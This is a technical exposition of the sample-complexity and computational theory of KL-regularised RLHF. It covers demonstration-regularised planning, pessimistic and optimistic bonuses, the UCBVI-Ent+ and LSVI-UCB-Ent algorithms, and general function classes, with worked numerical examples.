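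The conditions also limit how far the planned policy can move from the clone. Substituting N ≥ H²D/ε into λ = Nε/(DH) gives λ ≥ H, and λ grows with the number of demonstrations. For text, the regularised optimum multiplies the clone's probability of each response by exp((r̂(y) − V₁)/λ), where V₁ is the optimal regularised value for the prompt. Since r̂(y) and V₁ both lie between 0 and H, this factor is between 1/e and e. If the clone gives an answer once in a thousand samples, the planned policy gives it at most about 2.7 times in a thousand. With the constants in the proof, λ is at least 4H and the factor is at most about 1.28.

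This part of the argument uses H only as the largest possible total reward, so if a response gets a single score between 0 and 1, the condition becomes λ ≥ 1. Of the three weights in the first section's worked example, only λ = 5 satisfies it, and with that weight planning raised the average reward only from 0.25 to 0.27.

Such a small change is at least easy to compute for text. The learner draws responses y from the clone, accepting each with probability exp((r̂(y) − H)/λ), until it accepts one. Accepted responses follow the Gibbs policy exactly, and for λ ≥ H each takes at most e ≈ 2.7 draws on average.

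### Why a large KL weight replaces pessimism

A planner that searches for high fitted rewards tends to find trajectories whose reward r̂ overestimates. Offline methods usually guard against this with pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward where data are scarce. Their sample bounds also contain a concentrability coefficient, which measures how poorly the data cover the policies of interest. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio of a response's probability under one of these policies to its probability under the policy that generated the data.

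*Demonstration-Regularized RL* needs neither, because λ keeps the planner near its data. Let K′ be KL_traj(π^RL ‖ π^BC) and let e = r* − r̂ be the error on a trajectory. The proof uses the inequality

E_BC[e] − E_RL[e] ≤ √(2vK′) + (H/3)K′,

where the two averages run over trajectories of the clone and of π^RL. The preferences make v small, and the penalty should make K′ small.

There is a circularity here, since overrated trajectories can draw the planner away from the clone and so increase K′. Let B be the amount by which the reward errors favour π^RL over the expert. Under the fitted reward r̂, the regularised value of π^RL is at most ε_RL below the expert's. Combining this with the expert's gap ε_E gives

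K′ ≤ K + (ε_E + ε_RL + B)/λ.

Substituting this into the bound on the reward errors puts B on both sides, with a coefficient of 2H/(3λ) on the right. For λ ≥ H, the coefficient is at most 2/3, and solving for B multiplies the other terms by up to 3. For λ ≤ 2H/3, the inequality no longer limits B, so a designer who lowers λ that far to get more reward from the planner loses this guarantee. The argument also requires the compared trajectories to come from the policy in the penalty. If they come from an older model, v is the error on that model's trajectories, but the proof needs the error on the clone's trajectories.

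A clone close to a near-optimal expert already covers good trajectories, so an earlier lower bound for offline RLHF does not apply to this setting.

### What the preferences add to cloning

The corollary needs so many demonstrations that the clone may already be good enough. The condition 4HK ≤ ε/5 means that K is at most ε/(20H). For a deterministic expert, the paper proves that the clone's return is at most 5HK below the expert's, which is at most ε/4 here. Adding the expert's own gap of ε/15 puts the clone within ε/3 of the optimum, a better guarantee than the full pipeline's. The paper acknowledges that fine-tuning would not improve on the clone in this case, and that the same is true of an optimal expert, even a stochastic one, if the learner uses a different cloning algorithm designed for finite models. Its defence is that real experts are neither deterministic nor optimal.

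For a stochastic, slightly suboptimal expert, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the clone's loss is at most ε/15 + H√(K/2), which equals ε/15 + √(Hε/40) when K = ε/(20H). For H = 5 this gives the following bounds.

| Target ε | Bound for the clone alone | Bound after reward fitting and planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

In the worked example, 60,000 comparisons improve the guarantee from 0.12 to 0.1. The advantage grows at higher precision. It is unlikely to come from a loose bound for cloning, because Foster, Block and Misra prove a lower bound under which a square-root rate is unavoidable for stochastic experts in general.

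The corollary can't explain how RLHF produces answers much better than its demonstrations, since it assumes that the expert is within ε/15 of the best possible return. The more general bound allows a worse expert but includes the term 3ε_E. If the expert's loss ε_E is 0.2, the bound permits a final loss of 0.6, three times the loss from perfect imitation.

### Explicit pessimism and its computational cost

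A developer without a near-optimal expert, or who wants a smaller λ, can use pessimism directly. The learner subtracts the bonus that an optimistic learner would add. Suppose the data contain 900 ratings of response A, averaging 0.6, and four ratings of response B, averaging 0.8. With a bonus of 1/√n, the pessimistic scores are 0.57 for A and 0.30 for B, so the learner prefers A. The optimistic scores would be 0.63 and 1.30, so an optimistic learner would try B. That makes sense if the learner will see the result, but an offline learner gets no further data.

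Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, analyse this idea for single-step problems with a general class of reward functions. The data are noisy rewards for responses sampled from the reference policy π₀. Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a bonus, and outputs the Gibbs policy of the lowered reward. The bonus for a prompt x and response y is proportional to the square root of

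C(x, y) = max over f, g of (f(x, y) − g(x, y))² / E[(f − g)²],

where f and g range over the reward class and the expectation is over prompts and responses from π₀. C is large when two functions can nearly agree on typical data and still disagree about y.

Let C* be the average of C over responses from the optimal regularised policy. If C* is finite, a condition called single-policy concentrability, the algorithm comes within ε of the best J with about C*/(λε) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the class. Earlier guarantees either needed 1/ε² samples, as with Xiong and colleagues' offline algorithm, or required a bound on C for every prompt and response.

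The difference between the two conditions can be huge. If the class contains all reward functions, C is 1/π₀(y). In the first section's example, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest C is then 10, and C* is about 5.2 at λ = 0.5. Adding a worthless fourth response with a reference probability of one in a million raises the largest C to a million but raises C* by only about 0.5, because the optimal policy rarely gives that response.

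Pessimism needs the data to cover only the optimal policy. A policy's shortfall in J is λ times its KL divergence from the optimal (Gibbs) policy. The learner's shortfall is therefore of order 1/λ times the average squared reward error under some policy between the optimal one and the learner's. A pessimistic estimate errs only downwards, so using it in place of the true reward moves probability away from the responses it underrates most. The average squared error is therefore largest under the optimal policy. An optimistic estimate would move probability towards the most overrated responses, which the data may hardly cover.

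This result is about J, whereas the RLHF corollary bounds the loss in true reward. The result for J allows any λ and needs no expert, but the policy with the best J can still have a low reward if π₀ rarely gives good responses.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove a similar bound for preferences. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and subtract a bonus that is unaffected by any shift common to all responses to a prompt. Read literally, their formula allows a different shift for each response, which would make every bonus zero. For rewards between 0 and R, their bound contains a factor of e^R, the same order as a single factor of ζ. Their method also flips labels at random to protect the people who gave them. If it flips 27 per cent, the bound requires about 4.7 times as many labels as it would without flipping.

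Computing the bonus is the main difficulty. For linear rewards with d-dimensional features φ, C(x, y) is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data distribution. After inverting Σ once, the learner needs about d² operations per response. For neural networks, computing C(x, y) requires a non-convex search over pairs of networks, repeated for every response whose lowered reward the learner needs. An optimistic algorithm requires the same kind of calculation, but adds the result instead of subtracting it. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues also has to sample from the Gibbs policy. If the lowered rewards are clipped to lie between 0 and 1, rejection sampling can take up to e^(1/λ) draws per response on average, which is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

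## Planning with bonuses in finite and linear models

Once the learner has a reference policy, a fitted reward and a KL weight, it still has to find a policy with a high regularised value in an environment whose transitions it doesn't know. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives two planners for this, UCBVI-Ent+ for finite models and LSVI-UCB-Ent for linear MDPs. Both add bonuses to their value estimates and run in polynomial time without calling an oracle.

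### The finite planner

UCBVI stands for "upper confidence bound value iteration". UCBVI-Ent+ treats the reward r_h(s, a) as a known function, so in RLHF the learner plugs in the fitted reward, and the bonuses cover only the uncertainty about transitions. Every episode starts in the same state s₁, but random prompts fit this setup if the environment draws the prompt in an added first step.

The learner estimates transitions by counting. If it has taken action a in state s at step h on n occasions, and k of them led to state s′, its estimate p̂_h(s′ | s, a) is k/n. The bonus for that state and action is

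b_h(s, a) = H √(2ℓ(n)/n), with ℓ(n) = log(2SAH/δ) + S log(e(1 + n)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This formula comes from a standard concentration result. With high probability, the KL divergence of p̂ from the true distribution p is at most ℓ(n)/n for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between p̂ and p then sum to at most √(2ℓ(n)/n). A function with values between 0 and H can't change its average by more than H times this sum, so the bonus covers the error in the expected next value for any such value function.

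The previous section's example has S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 5 steps. With δ = 0.05, the bonus is 5.7 after 100 visits, 2.1 after 1,000 and 0.26 after 100,000. It exceeds 5, the largest possible return, for the first 136 visits.

Before each episode, the learner computes optimistic values backwards from the last step, starting with V⁺_{H+1} = 0:

Q⁺_h(s, a) = clip( r_h(s, a) + Σ p̂_h(s′ | s, a) V⁺_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s, a), 0, H ),
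V⁺_h(s) = λ log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q⁺_h(s, a)/λ),
π⁺_h(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp((Q⁺_h(s, a) − V⁺_h(s))/λ).

Here clip(x, 0, H) replaces a number below 0 by 0 and one above H by H. Clipping is safe because the optimal regularised values already lie in this range. They are at least 0 because the reference policy has zero penalty and a non-negative reward, and at most H because no policy earns more than H. Apart from the clipping, this is the first section's recursion for a known model, with p̂ in place of p and a bonus added.

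An induction shows that these values are upper bounds. Suppose V⁺_{h+1} is at least the optimal value V_{h+1} in every state. Before clipping, Q⁺_h then exceeds the optimal Q_h by at least b_h plus the error of p̂ in averaging V_{h+1}, and b_h is large enough to make this sum non-negative. The log-partition value increases with each Q-value, so V⁺_h is an upper bound too. A second backward pass subtracts the bonus to give lower bounds Q⁻ and V⁻.

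Without a KL penalty, a learner could explore by following its optimistic policy, but here the penalty keeps that policy, π⁺, too close to the clone. At λ = 5 in the example, π⁺ can make an action at most e times as likely as the clone does, however large the bonus, so it rarely tries the clone's rare actions.

UCBVI-Ent+ therefore forces some exploration. Before each episode, it draws an integer h′ uniformly from 0 to H. It follows π⁺ at every step except h′, where it takes the action with the widest confidence interval, Q⁺ − Q⁻. If h′ is 0, it follows π⁺ throughout. With five steps, an average of five episodes in six contain one forced action. The guarantee doesn't penalise these actions, because it covers only the policy returned at the end. The algorithm therefore suits a simulator better than a system where bad episodes harm someone.

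The learner also computes a bound g on how far π⁺ falls short of the best regularised value:

g_h(s) = clip( Σ π⁺_h(a | s) [ (1 + 1/H) Σ p̂_h(s′ | s, a) g_{h+1}(s′) + b′_h(s, a) ] + (1/(2λ)) max_a (Q⁺_h − Q⁻_h)², 0, H ),

with b′ = min(5H²ℓ(n)/n, H) and g_{H+1} = 0. The squared width bounds the loss from choosing badly at step h, and the bracket carries back the losses from later steps. Since the learner has to average those later losses with p̂ instead of p, it multiplies them by 1 + 1/H and adds b′. The factor compounds to at most e over the episode. When g_1(s₁) falls to ε or below, the learner stops and returns π⁺.

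The rule depends on the data, so it can stop well before the worst-case bound, but it still needs many episodes. At the first step of the example, b′ alone exceeds 0.1 until an action has about 175,000 visits. If visits are spread evenly over the 40 state-action pairs at each later step, g cannot reach 0.1 before about 32 million episodes.

The amount of computation is small by comparison. The learner sums over S possible next states for each step, state and action, which takes S²AH = 2,000 multiplications in the example. It does this for Q⁺, Q⁻ and g, so an episode takes about 6,000 multiplications, plus 400 exponentials for the two log-partition values.

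In text generation, by contrast, the transitions are known, so both bonuses can be zero. Q⁺ and Q⁻ then coincide, g is zero, and the stopping rule holds before the first episode. The planner's sample guarantee is therefore of no use for language models. The planner is also too slow for them, because its backward pass still has to visit every possible beginning of a text.

### Why the error enters squared

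Let F(x) = λ log Σ π₀(a) exp(x_a/λ) be the log-partition value of a vector x of Q-values. Its gradient is the Gibbs policy for x. The penalty λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) is strongly convex in π, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic, with a constant proportional to λ. This limits how quickly the Gibbs policy can change with x, and gives

F(x) ≤ F(x′) + Σ π′(a)(x_a − x′_a) + (1/(2λ)) max_a (x_a − x′_a)²,

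where π′ is the Gibbs policy for x′. Now let x be the optimal Q-values and x′ the optimistic ones, so that F(x) is V, F(x′) is V⁺ and π′ is π⁺. Write Ṽ and Q̃ for the regularised values of π⁺ in the true environment. Both V⁺ and Ṽ are averages of Q-values under π⁺ minus the same KL penalty. Subtracting Ṽ from both sides cancels the penalty and also Q⁺, which leaves

V_h − Ṽ_h ≤ Σ π⁺_h(a)(Q_h − Q̃_h) + (1/(2λ)) max_a (Q⁺_h − Q_h)².

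Since Q_h and Q̃_h contain the same reward, their difference is the expected shortfall at the next step. Repeating the argument up to the last step shows that the total shortfall of π⁺ is at most 1/(2λ) times the sum, over steps, of the expected value of max_a (Q⁺ − Q)² in the states that π⁺ reaches.

For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, with equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.5. A learner that overrates the first action by 0.2 chooses it 60 per cent of the time and loses 0.0098 in regularised value. If it overrates the action by 0.1, it chooses it 55 per cent of the time and loses 0.0025, about a quarter as much. Without the KL penalty, the learner always takes the action it rates higher. If that action is worse by 0.19 and the learner overrates it by 0.2, it loses 0.19, and halving both the gap and the error only halves the loss.

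Confidence intervals shrink like 1/√n. In the unregularised problem, the average loss after T episodes is therefore of order 1/√T, so reaching an average loss of ε takes of order 1/ε² episodes. With the KL penalty, the average loss is of order 1/(λT), so it takes of order 1/(λε) episodes.

The penalty alone doesn't produce this rate. The earlier algorithm UCBVI-Ent, from *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023), also plans optimistically for a regularised objective, but its stopping rule sums the bonuses without squaring them. It needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes, so demonstrations don't speed it up. RL-Explore-Ent, from the same paper, reaches the fast rate, but with H⁸S⁴A in place of H⁵S²A, which in the example means 12,500 times as many episodes.

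The forced actions of UCBVI-Ent+ make the squared bound usable. The bound contains a maximum over actions, including actions that π⁺ rarely takes, and following π⁺ would not shrink their confidence intervals. An episode that deviates at step h follows π⁺ until that step and then takes the action with the widest confidence interval. The maximum thus becomes an average over data that the learner collects.

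One can now account for each factor in the rate

H⁵S²A/(λε).

The width Q⁺ − Q⁻ is at most a sum of bonuses over the remaining steps, each proportional to H√(ℓ(n)/n). Squaring the width gives H² from the range of the values and a third factor of H because the sum has up to H terms. Dividing the episodes among H + 1 exploring policies adds a fourth factor of H, and summing the losses over all steps adds a fifth. For each state-action pair, the 1/n terms sum to only a logarithm over the whole run, so summing over all pairs contributes a factor of SA. A second factor of S comes from ℓ(n), because the learner estimates S probabilities for every pair.

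This last factor may be an artefact of the proof. Optimism only requires the bonus to cover the error for the optimal value function, which is fixed in advance, and a bonus for one fixed function needs no S. But the proof later applies the same inequality to V⁺ − V⁻, which depends on the data.

### From counts to features

Counting visits fails when the learner rarely sees a state twice. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem for linear MDPs without a KL penalty. Its algorithm, least-squares value iteration with UCB (LSVI-UCB), was the first for this setting to achieve polynomial running time and sample complexity without a simulator that can restart from arbitrary states.

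LSVI-UCB also works backwards through the episode. At step h it takes each past transition i, with feature vector φᵢ, and forms the target yᵢ, the reward plus the optimistic value of the state that followed. It then fits the targets by ridge regression:

Λ = ρI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ, ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ.

In a linear MDP, the expected target is φᵢᵀw for some vector w, so yᵢ = φᵢᵀw + zᵢ with noise zᵢ. Substituting this into the formula for ŵ gives the prediction error at a new feature vector φ:

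φᵀ(ŵ − w) = φᵀΛ⁻¹( Σ φᵢzᵢ − ρw ).

Write u for the vector in brackets. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √(uᵀΛ⁻¹u). The second factor doesn't depend on φ, and with high probability it is below some number c. The bonus is therefore

c √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The bonus is called elliptical because the vectors φ with the same bonus form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that the data cover well.

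Suppose there are two features, ρ = 1, and we have observed (1, 0) 100 times and (0, 1) once, so Λ = diag(101, 2). Then √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is √(1/101) ≈ 0.10 for the first direction and √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 for the second. For a mixed vector such as (0.6, 0.8), it is √(0.36/101 + 0.64/2) ≈ 0.57, nearly all of it due to the second direction. One more observation of (0, 1) lowers 0.71 to 0.58. Jin and colleagues point out that 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as an effective number of observations in the direction φ, which here is 101 for the first direction and 2 for the second. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus is c/√(n + ρ), much like the bonus in the finite planner.

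The multiplier c has to be of order dH. The targets contain V⁺, which the learner computed from the same data, so the noise bound must hold for every V⁺ that the algorithm might produce. Describing one such function takes about d² numbers, mostly the entries of Λ, and the square root of this count gives the factor d in c.

LSVI-UCB-Ent keeps the regression and the bonus but replaces the maximum over actions with the log-partition value, clipped between 0 and H. It also runs a second regression for the lower bounds and forces one action in each episode. For d = 2, H = 5, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, its formula gives c ≈ 1,540. The bonus in a given direction then stays above H until that direction has about 95,000 effective observations. The values 0.10 and 0.71 show only the relative sizes of the bonuses.

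The linear planner has no data-dependent stopping rule. The stopping rule for finite models relies on an inequality for the error of p̂, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* leaves open how to adapt it to linear models. LSVI-UCB-Ent instead runs for a fixed number of episodes T and returns a uniform mixture of its optimistic policies. The learner has to store all of these policies, because using the mixture requires drawing one at random at the start of each episode.

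The paper gives the number of episodes as H⁵d²/(λε), but its proof appears to support only H⁵d³/(λε). The proof sums the squared elliptical terms over all episodes, and this sum is at most a multiple of log det Λ. The determinant is a product of d eigenvalues of size up to about T, so its logarithm can be as large as d log T. The proof replaces this logarithm with log(T + 1), which omits a factor of d. Since c² contributes d², the product should be d³. LSVI-UCB needs d³H³/ε² episodes, which has the same power of d as the corrected bound.

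The linear planner also takes far longer to run than the finite one, though both run in polynomial time. At episode t, each backward step evaluates V⁺ at the t states that followed past actions, computing A bonuses per state at about d² operations each. Jin and colleagues give a total of order d²AHT² for T episodes. For d = 40, A = 4, H = 5, λ = 5 and ε = 0.1, even the printed rate means 10 million episodes and about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about a century at a billion operations per second. At that speed, the finite planner's 2.5 million episodes in the running example take about 15 seconds. These figures leave out the constants in the rates.

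*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) later improved the sample bound for linear MDPs without a KL penalty. It uses weighted regression and a bonus based on the variance of the next value instead of its range H. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB+, is computationally efficient and has the best possible regret up to logarithmic factors. The first version of the proof constructed the optimistic value function incorrectly. The corrected version uses a construction by other researchers in which the value function rarely changes.

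### What makes the planners run in polynomial time

Both planners depend on a closed-form bonus, a function class that contains the backup of every bounded function, and an action set small enough to sum over.

The learner uses the bonus to compute every entry of Q⁺ and Q⁻ and to find the action with the widest interval. In the finite case, a formula gives the bonus from a single count, and in the linear case, a formula gives it in about d² operations. There is no such formula for arbitrary classes.

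The regression is valid if the expected target, r plus the average of V⁺ over next states, is linear in the features, as the derivation of the elliptical bonus assumes. A linear MDP has this closure property even though V⁺ itself isn't linear, since it contains square roots, a log-partition value and clipping. The transition probabilities have the form φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′) and the rewards the form φ(s, a)ᵀθ, so for every bounded function V the expected target is φ(s, a)ᵀ(θ + Σ V(s′)μ(s′)). In a finite model the condition holds trivially, because a table can store any function of states and actions. Completeness in the usual sense isn't enough, because it covers only backups of functions in the class, and Q⁺ leaves the linear class as soon as the learner adds a bonus.

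Jin and colleagues note that their proof needs closure only for the value functions that the algorithm can produce, which may help when the features have special structure. In general, though, assuming closure is not much weaker than assuming linear transitions. They also show that, in a finite state space where each state has two actions with different features, linear functions are closed under every policy's backup only if the transitions are linear.

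If the transitions and rewards of the true environment are within ν of a linear model, LSVI-UCB with a larger bonus has an additional error of at most order νdH², which more episodes don't reduce. For d = 40 and H = 5, νdH² is 1,000ν, so keeping it below 0.1 requires a linear model accurate to about one part in 10,000.

The planners sum over all actions to compute the log-partition value, and compare all actions to find the widest interval. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is small enough to enumerate, since a language model already computes a probability for each token. But with 4,000 features, computing the elliptical bonuses for one state would take 800 billion operations, and the backward pass requires them at every stored state. If an action is a whole response, there are too many actions to sum over.

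The finite planner must also enumerate all states. The linear planner avoids this because it evaluates V⁺ only at states that it has visited.

### When demonstrations reduce the number of episodes

With the recommended λ = Nε/(SAH), the finite rate becomes H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) episodes after N demonstrations. In the linear case, where λ = Nε/(dH), the paper's rate becomes H⁶d³/(Nε²), or H⁶d⁴/(Nε²) with the missing factor of d restored.

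A learner without demonstrations can use an ordinary optimistic algorithm. The best regret bound that Jin and colleagues cite for finite models is of order √(H³SAT) over T episodes. Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives H³SA/ε² episodes, which is 500,000 in the example. This number and the table omit constants and logarithms.

| Demonstrations N | KL weight λ | Planning episodes by the formula |
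|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 25 million |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2.5 million |
| 50,000 | 25 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 250,000 |

The two bounds are equal at N = H³S²A = 50,000. The target ε cancels, so higher precision doesn't change this number.

However, the detailed theorem for UCBVI-Ent+ assumes λ ≤ H, which excludes the last two rows. For larger λ, the term b′ in the stopping rule dominates and doesn't shrink as λ grows. The same proof then gives H⁴S²A/ε episodes, or 2.5 million in the example, however many demonstrations there are. So the bound as proved never beats the one without demonstrations at ε = 0.1, and does so only when ε is below 1/(HS) = 0.02.

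The cap comes from the stopping rule, so one can remove it by planning as LSVI-UCB-Ent does, which runs for a fixed number of episodes and outputs a mixture of policies. The analysis then needs only the squared widths, and 50,000 demonstrations is again the correct threshold. However, the learner can no longer stop early in an easy environment. RLHF with a fitted reward needs this change anyway, because its guarantee requires λ to be at least 4H.

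Demonstrations reduce the number of episodes needed because they leave the planner less to learn. The squared-error bound is at most H³/(2λ), because clipped values are off by at most H. When λ exceeds H³/(2ε), which is 625 in the example, the planner needs no data, since the clone is already within ε of the best regularised value.

Each upper bound gives a number of episodes that is enough for every finite model of a given size, but the method may need far fewer. A larger bound with demonstrations, as at N = 10,000, therefore doesn't show that demonstrations are useless. The planner's analysis may be loose, and the extra factor of S suggests that it is. A learner can also ignore the demonstrations and run the ordinary algorithm, so the smaller of the two bounds always applies.

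The comparison is more informative when the bound with demonstrations is smaller. The ordinary algorithm's regret matches a lower bound up to logarithms, so a better analysis of learning without demonstrations couldn't shrink the gap much. Strictly, that lower bound is on the reward lost during learning, while the planner only has to return one good policy. The threshold of 50,000 is also uncertain because it scales with the ratio of the omitted constants. With constants and logarithms included, the bound for UCBVI-Ent+ at λ = 5 is nearly 40 trillion episodes.

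In linear models, the break-even number of demonstrations depends even more on the choice of benchmark. The paper's rate breaks even with LSVI-UCB at H³ = 125 demonstrations. Restoring the factor of d raises this to H³d, or 5,000 for d = 40. LSVI-UCB is not optimal, so breaking even with LSVI-UCB+ would require more demonstrations.

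## Extending bonuses to general function classes

The planners for finite and linear models need a formula for the bonus, a function class that contains the backup of every bounded function, and an action set small enough to sum over. A class of neural networks that score whole responses may meet none of these requirements. The sample bounds still hold under further assumptions, but computations that had a formula must be done by search.

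### The bonus as a search over pairs

In the single-step problem, the learner only has to estimate a reward. Suppose it has seen noisy rewards for some prompts and responses (xᵢ, yᵢ) and has a class F of N candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues define the uncertainty at a new prompt and response as

U(x, y) = sup over f, g in F of |f(x, y) − g(x, y)| / √(ρ + Σ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − g(xᵢ, yᵢ))²),

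where ρ > 0 is a ridge term. Like C(x, y) in the offline bonus, U is large when two candidates nearly agree on the data but disagree about the new response. The bonus is min(1, βU), where β comes from the regression. Let f̂ be the least-squares fit and r* the true reward. With probability at least 1−δ, ρ + Σ(f̂ − r*)² stays below some β² of order log(NT/δ) for all T rounds. Since f̂ and r* are themselves a pair in F, they differ at (x, y) by at most βU. (The printed theorem sets β to 16 log(NT/δ), but its regret bound requires this to be β².)

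For example, let ρ = 1 and suppose the learner has tried response A 100 times and never tried response B. One pair of candidates differs by 0.1 on A and by 0.5 on B, so its ratio at B is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. Another pair agrees on A and differs by 0.3 on B, so its ratio is 0.3. After 400 trials of A in total, the first ratio drops to 0.22, but the second is still 0.3. More trials of A will not lower the second ratio, so the learner has to try B.

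For linear rewards θᵀφ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B, this search can be solved exactly. The difference of two candidates is wᵀφ for a vector w of length at most 2B. Making w longer increases the ratio, so the best w has length 2B, which makes ρ equal to (ρ/4B²)‖w‖². With Λ = (ρ/4B²)I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ, the ratio becomes |wᵀφ| / √(wᵀΛw). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its maximum is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the elliptical bonus of the previous section.

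The derivation works because the difference of two linear functions is linear, which turns a search over pairs into a search over one vector. The difference of two neural networks has no such simple form, and the ratio can have many local maxima as a function of their weights. Gradient ascent may stop at one of these and return too small a value. The bonus is then too small, and the learner's estimate may no longer be an upper bound. The learner also has to repeat the search whenever new data arrive, which an offline learner does not. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, write that this step "generally entails nontrivial optimization".

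Even for a small finite class, the gap between samples and computation is wide. With N = 2^20 candidates, about a million, the sample bound contains log N ≈ 14. For each input, brute force compares about 5.5 × 10^11 pairs, which takes nine minutes at a billion comparisons per second.

A slightly different bonus avoids searching over pairs of functions. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) uses the width of a confidence set, which contains every function whose squared distance from f̂ on the past data is below a threshold. The bonus is the largest value these functions take at the new input minus the smallest. Finding both extremes takes one pass over the million candidates. But a million candidates correspond to only 20 bits of parameters. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) settings, which is too many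 to enumerate and raises log N to about 11 billion.

If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two members, a regression oracle can compute the width. The learner adds an invented observation at the new input, with a target above any possible reward, and refits. Giving this observation more weight raises the fitted value there and worsens the fit to the old data. A binary search finds the weight at which the misfit reaches the threshold, which gives the largest value. Repeating the search with a very low target gives the smallest. A few dozen regressions per input are enough. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, because the average of two networks generally needs a larger network.

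### Why the regret is logarithmic

Zhao and colleagues call the single-step algorithm from the first section KL-UCB. In each round it samples from the Gibbs policy π_t of an optimistic reward r̃, the fitted reward plus the bonus. Let e = r̃ − r*, which is never negative if the bonus is valid. By the identity in the first section, π_t falls short of the best J by λ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Moving the reward gradually from r* to r̃ turns this into

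shortfall = (1/λ) ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(e) ds,

where Var_s is the variance under the Gibbs policy for r* + s·e. The variance is at most the average of e² under the same policy. As s grows, that policy shifts probability towards responses with a larger e, so the average of e² is largest at s = 1, where the policy is π_t.

Optimism therefore works online as pessimism does offline. A pessimistic learner needs data that covers the optimal policy, while an optimistic learner needs data from its own policy, which it samples from next.

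The overestimate e is at most twice the bonus, so Zhao and colleagues bound the regret by 4η times the sum of squared bonuses. They define the eluder dimension d as the largest possible sum of min(1, U²) over T rounds, so the regret is at most of order ηβ²d. Earlier analyses, including that of Xiong and colleagues, dropped the KL terms at this point and were left with the sum of the unsquared bonuses, which grows like √T.

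For N = 2^20, d = 10, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula 4ηβ²d gives about 196,000 after a million rounds, or 0.2 per round. After ten million rounds it rises only to 211,000, or 0.02 per round.

This is useful only if the eluder dimension is small. Wang and colleagues cite bounds on it of SA for tables, about d for linear functions of d features, and about d² for quadratic functions. For increasing functions of a linear score, the bound is about d times the squared ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. These bounds do not cover deep networks.

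### When no candidate is right

The argument so far requires the true reward to be in the class. Hong and colleagues drop this assumption. They let ζ be the smallest error that any candidate can achieve at every prompt and response at once. Their algorithm, MR-KL-UCB, adds ζ to the bonus and clips the optimistic reward to lie between 0 and 1. Its regret bound is of order

η ( d log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ).

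The average loss per round then can't be guaranteed to fall below about ζ²/λ. At λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.1 for ζ = 0.1 and 0.001 for ζ = 0.01. The learner also has to know ζ. If it doesn't, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses for ζ and using a selection method to choose among them.

The last term appears to lack a factor of d. Misspecification also distorts the fit, so f̂ can differ from the best candidate by about Tζ² in total squared error. For βU to cover that difference, β² must be at least as large, and the proof then gives ηdTζ². But the theorem keeps β² at order log(NT/δ).

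Linear rewards show that one can't drop the factor in general. A d-dimensional space can hold far more than d nearly orthogonal feature vectors. Suppose each of a huge number of responses has a different one of these vectors, and one unknown response has reward Δ while all others have reward 0. Ignoring logarithms, a linear function whose weight vector points along the good response's feature vector is within Δ/√d of every reward, so ζ is about Δ/√d. But the learner can find the good response only by trying responses one after another. With a uniform reference policy and λ smaller than Δ by a logarithmic factor, it loses about Δ/2 per round until it finds that response. The printed bound allows only ζ²/λ, which is about Δ/d.

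The theorem gives no running time for the search over pairs, because Hong and colleagues leave the regression and the bonuses to oracles.

### Backups of optimistic values

When the problem has several steps, the learner must also fit values by regression. As in the linear planner, this regression is valid only if the function class contains the backup of f̂ plus a bonus, which it usually does not.

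Wang and colleagues assume that the class contains the backup of every function of the state with values between 0 and H, as it does in finite models and linear MDPs. They expect the assumption to hold approximately for sufficiently expressive networks. Enlarging the class can only help satisfy the assumption, but it also increases the eluder dimension and log N.

Ordinary completeness requires the class to contain the backups of only its own functions. Adding a function, even one that was missing, can therefore break this assumption, because the new function's backup must also be in the class.

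The bonus also causes a statistical problem, because the confidence interval must hold for every bonus the learner might have used in its targets. In a linear model, the bonus has about d² parameters, but in a general class it depends on the whole dataset, and the logarithm of the number of possible bonuses can grow linearly with T.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by subsampling the data. A data point's sensitivity is the largest share it can contribute to the squared difference between two functions on the dataset. They keep each point with probability proportional to its sensitivity and count the kept points more often to compensate for the dropped ones. The sensitivities sum to at most about the eluder dimension times logarithmic factors, so a limited number of points is enough to describe the bonus.

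The proof's limit on the number of distinct points is loose. For an eluder dimension of 10, a million episodes of 5 steps, 2^20 candidates and δ = 0.05, it allows about 800 million, although the dataset has only 5 million points. Computing each stored point's sensitivity also requires another search over pairs of functions.

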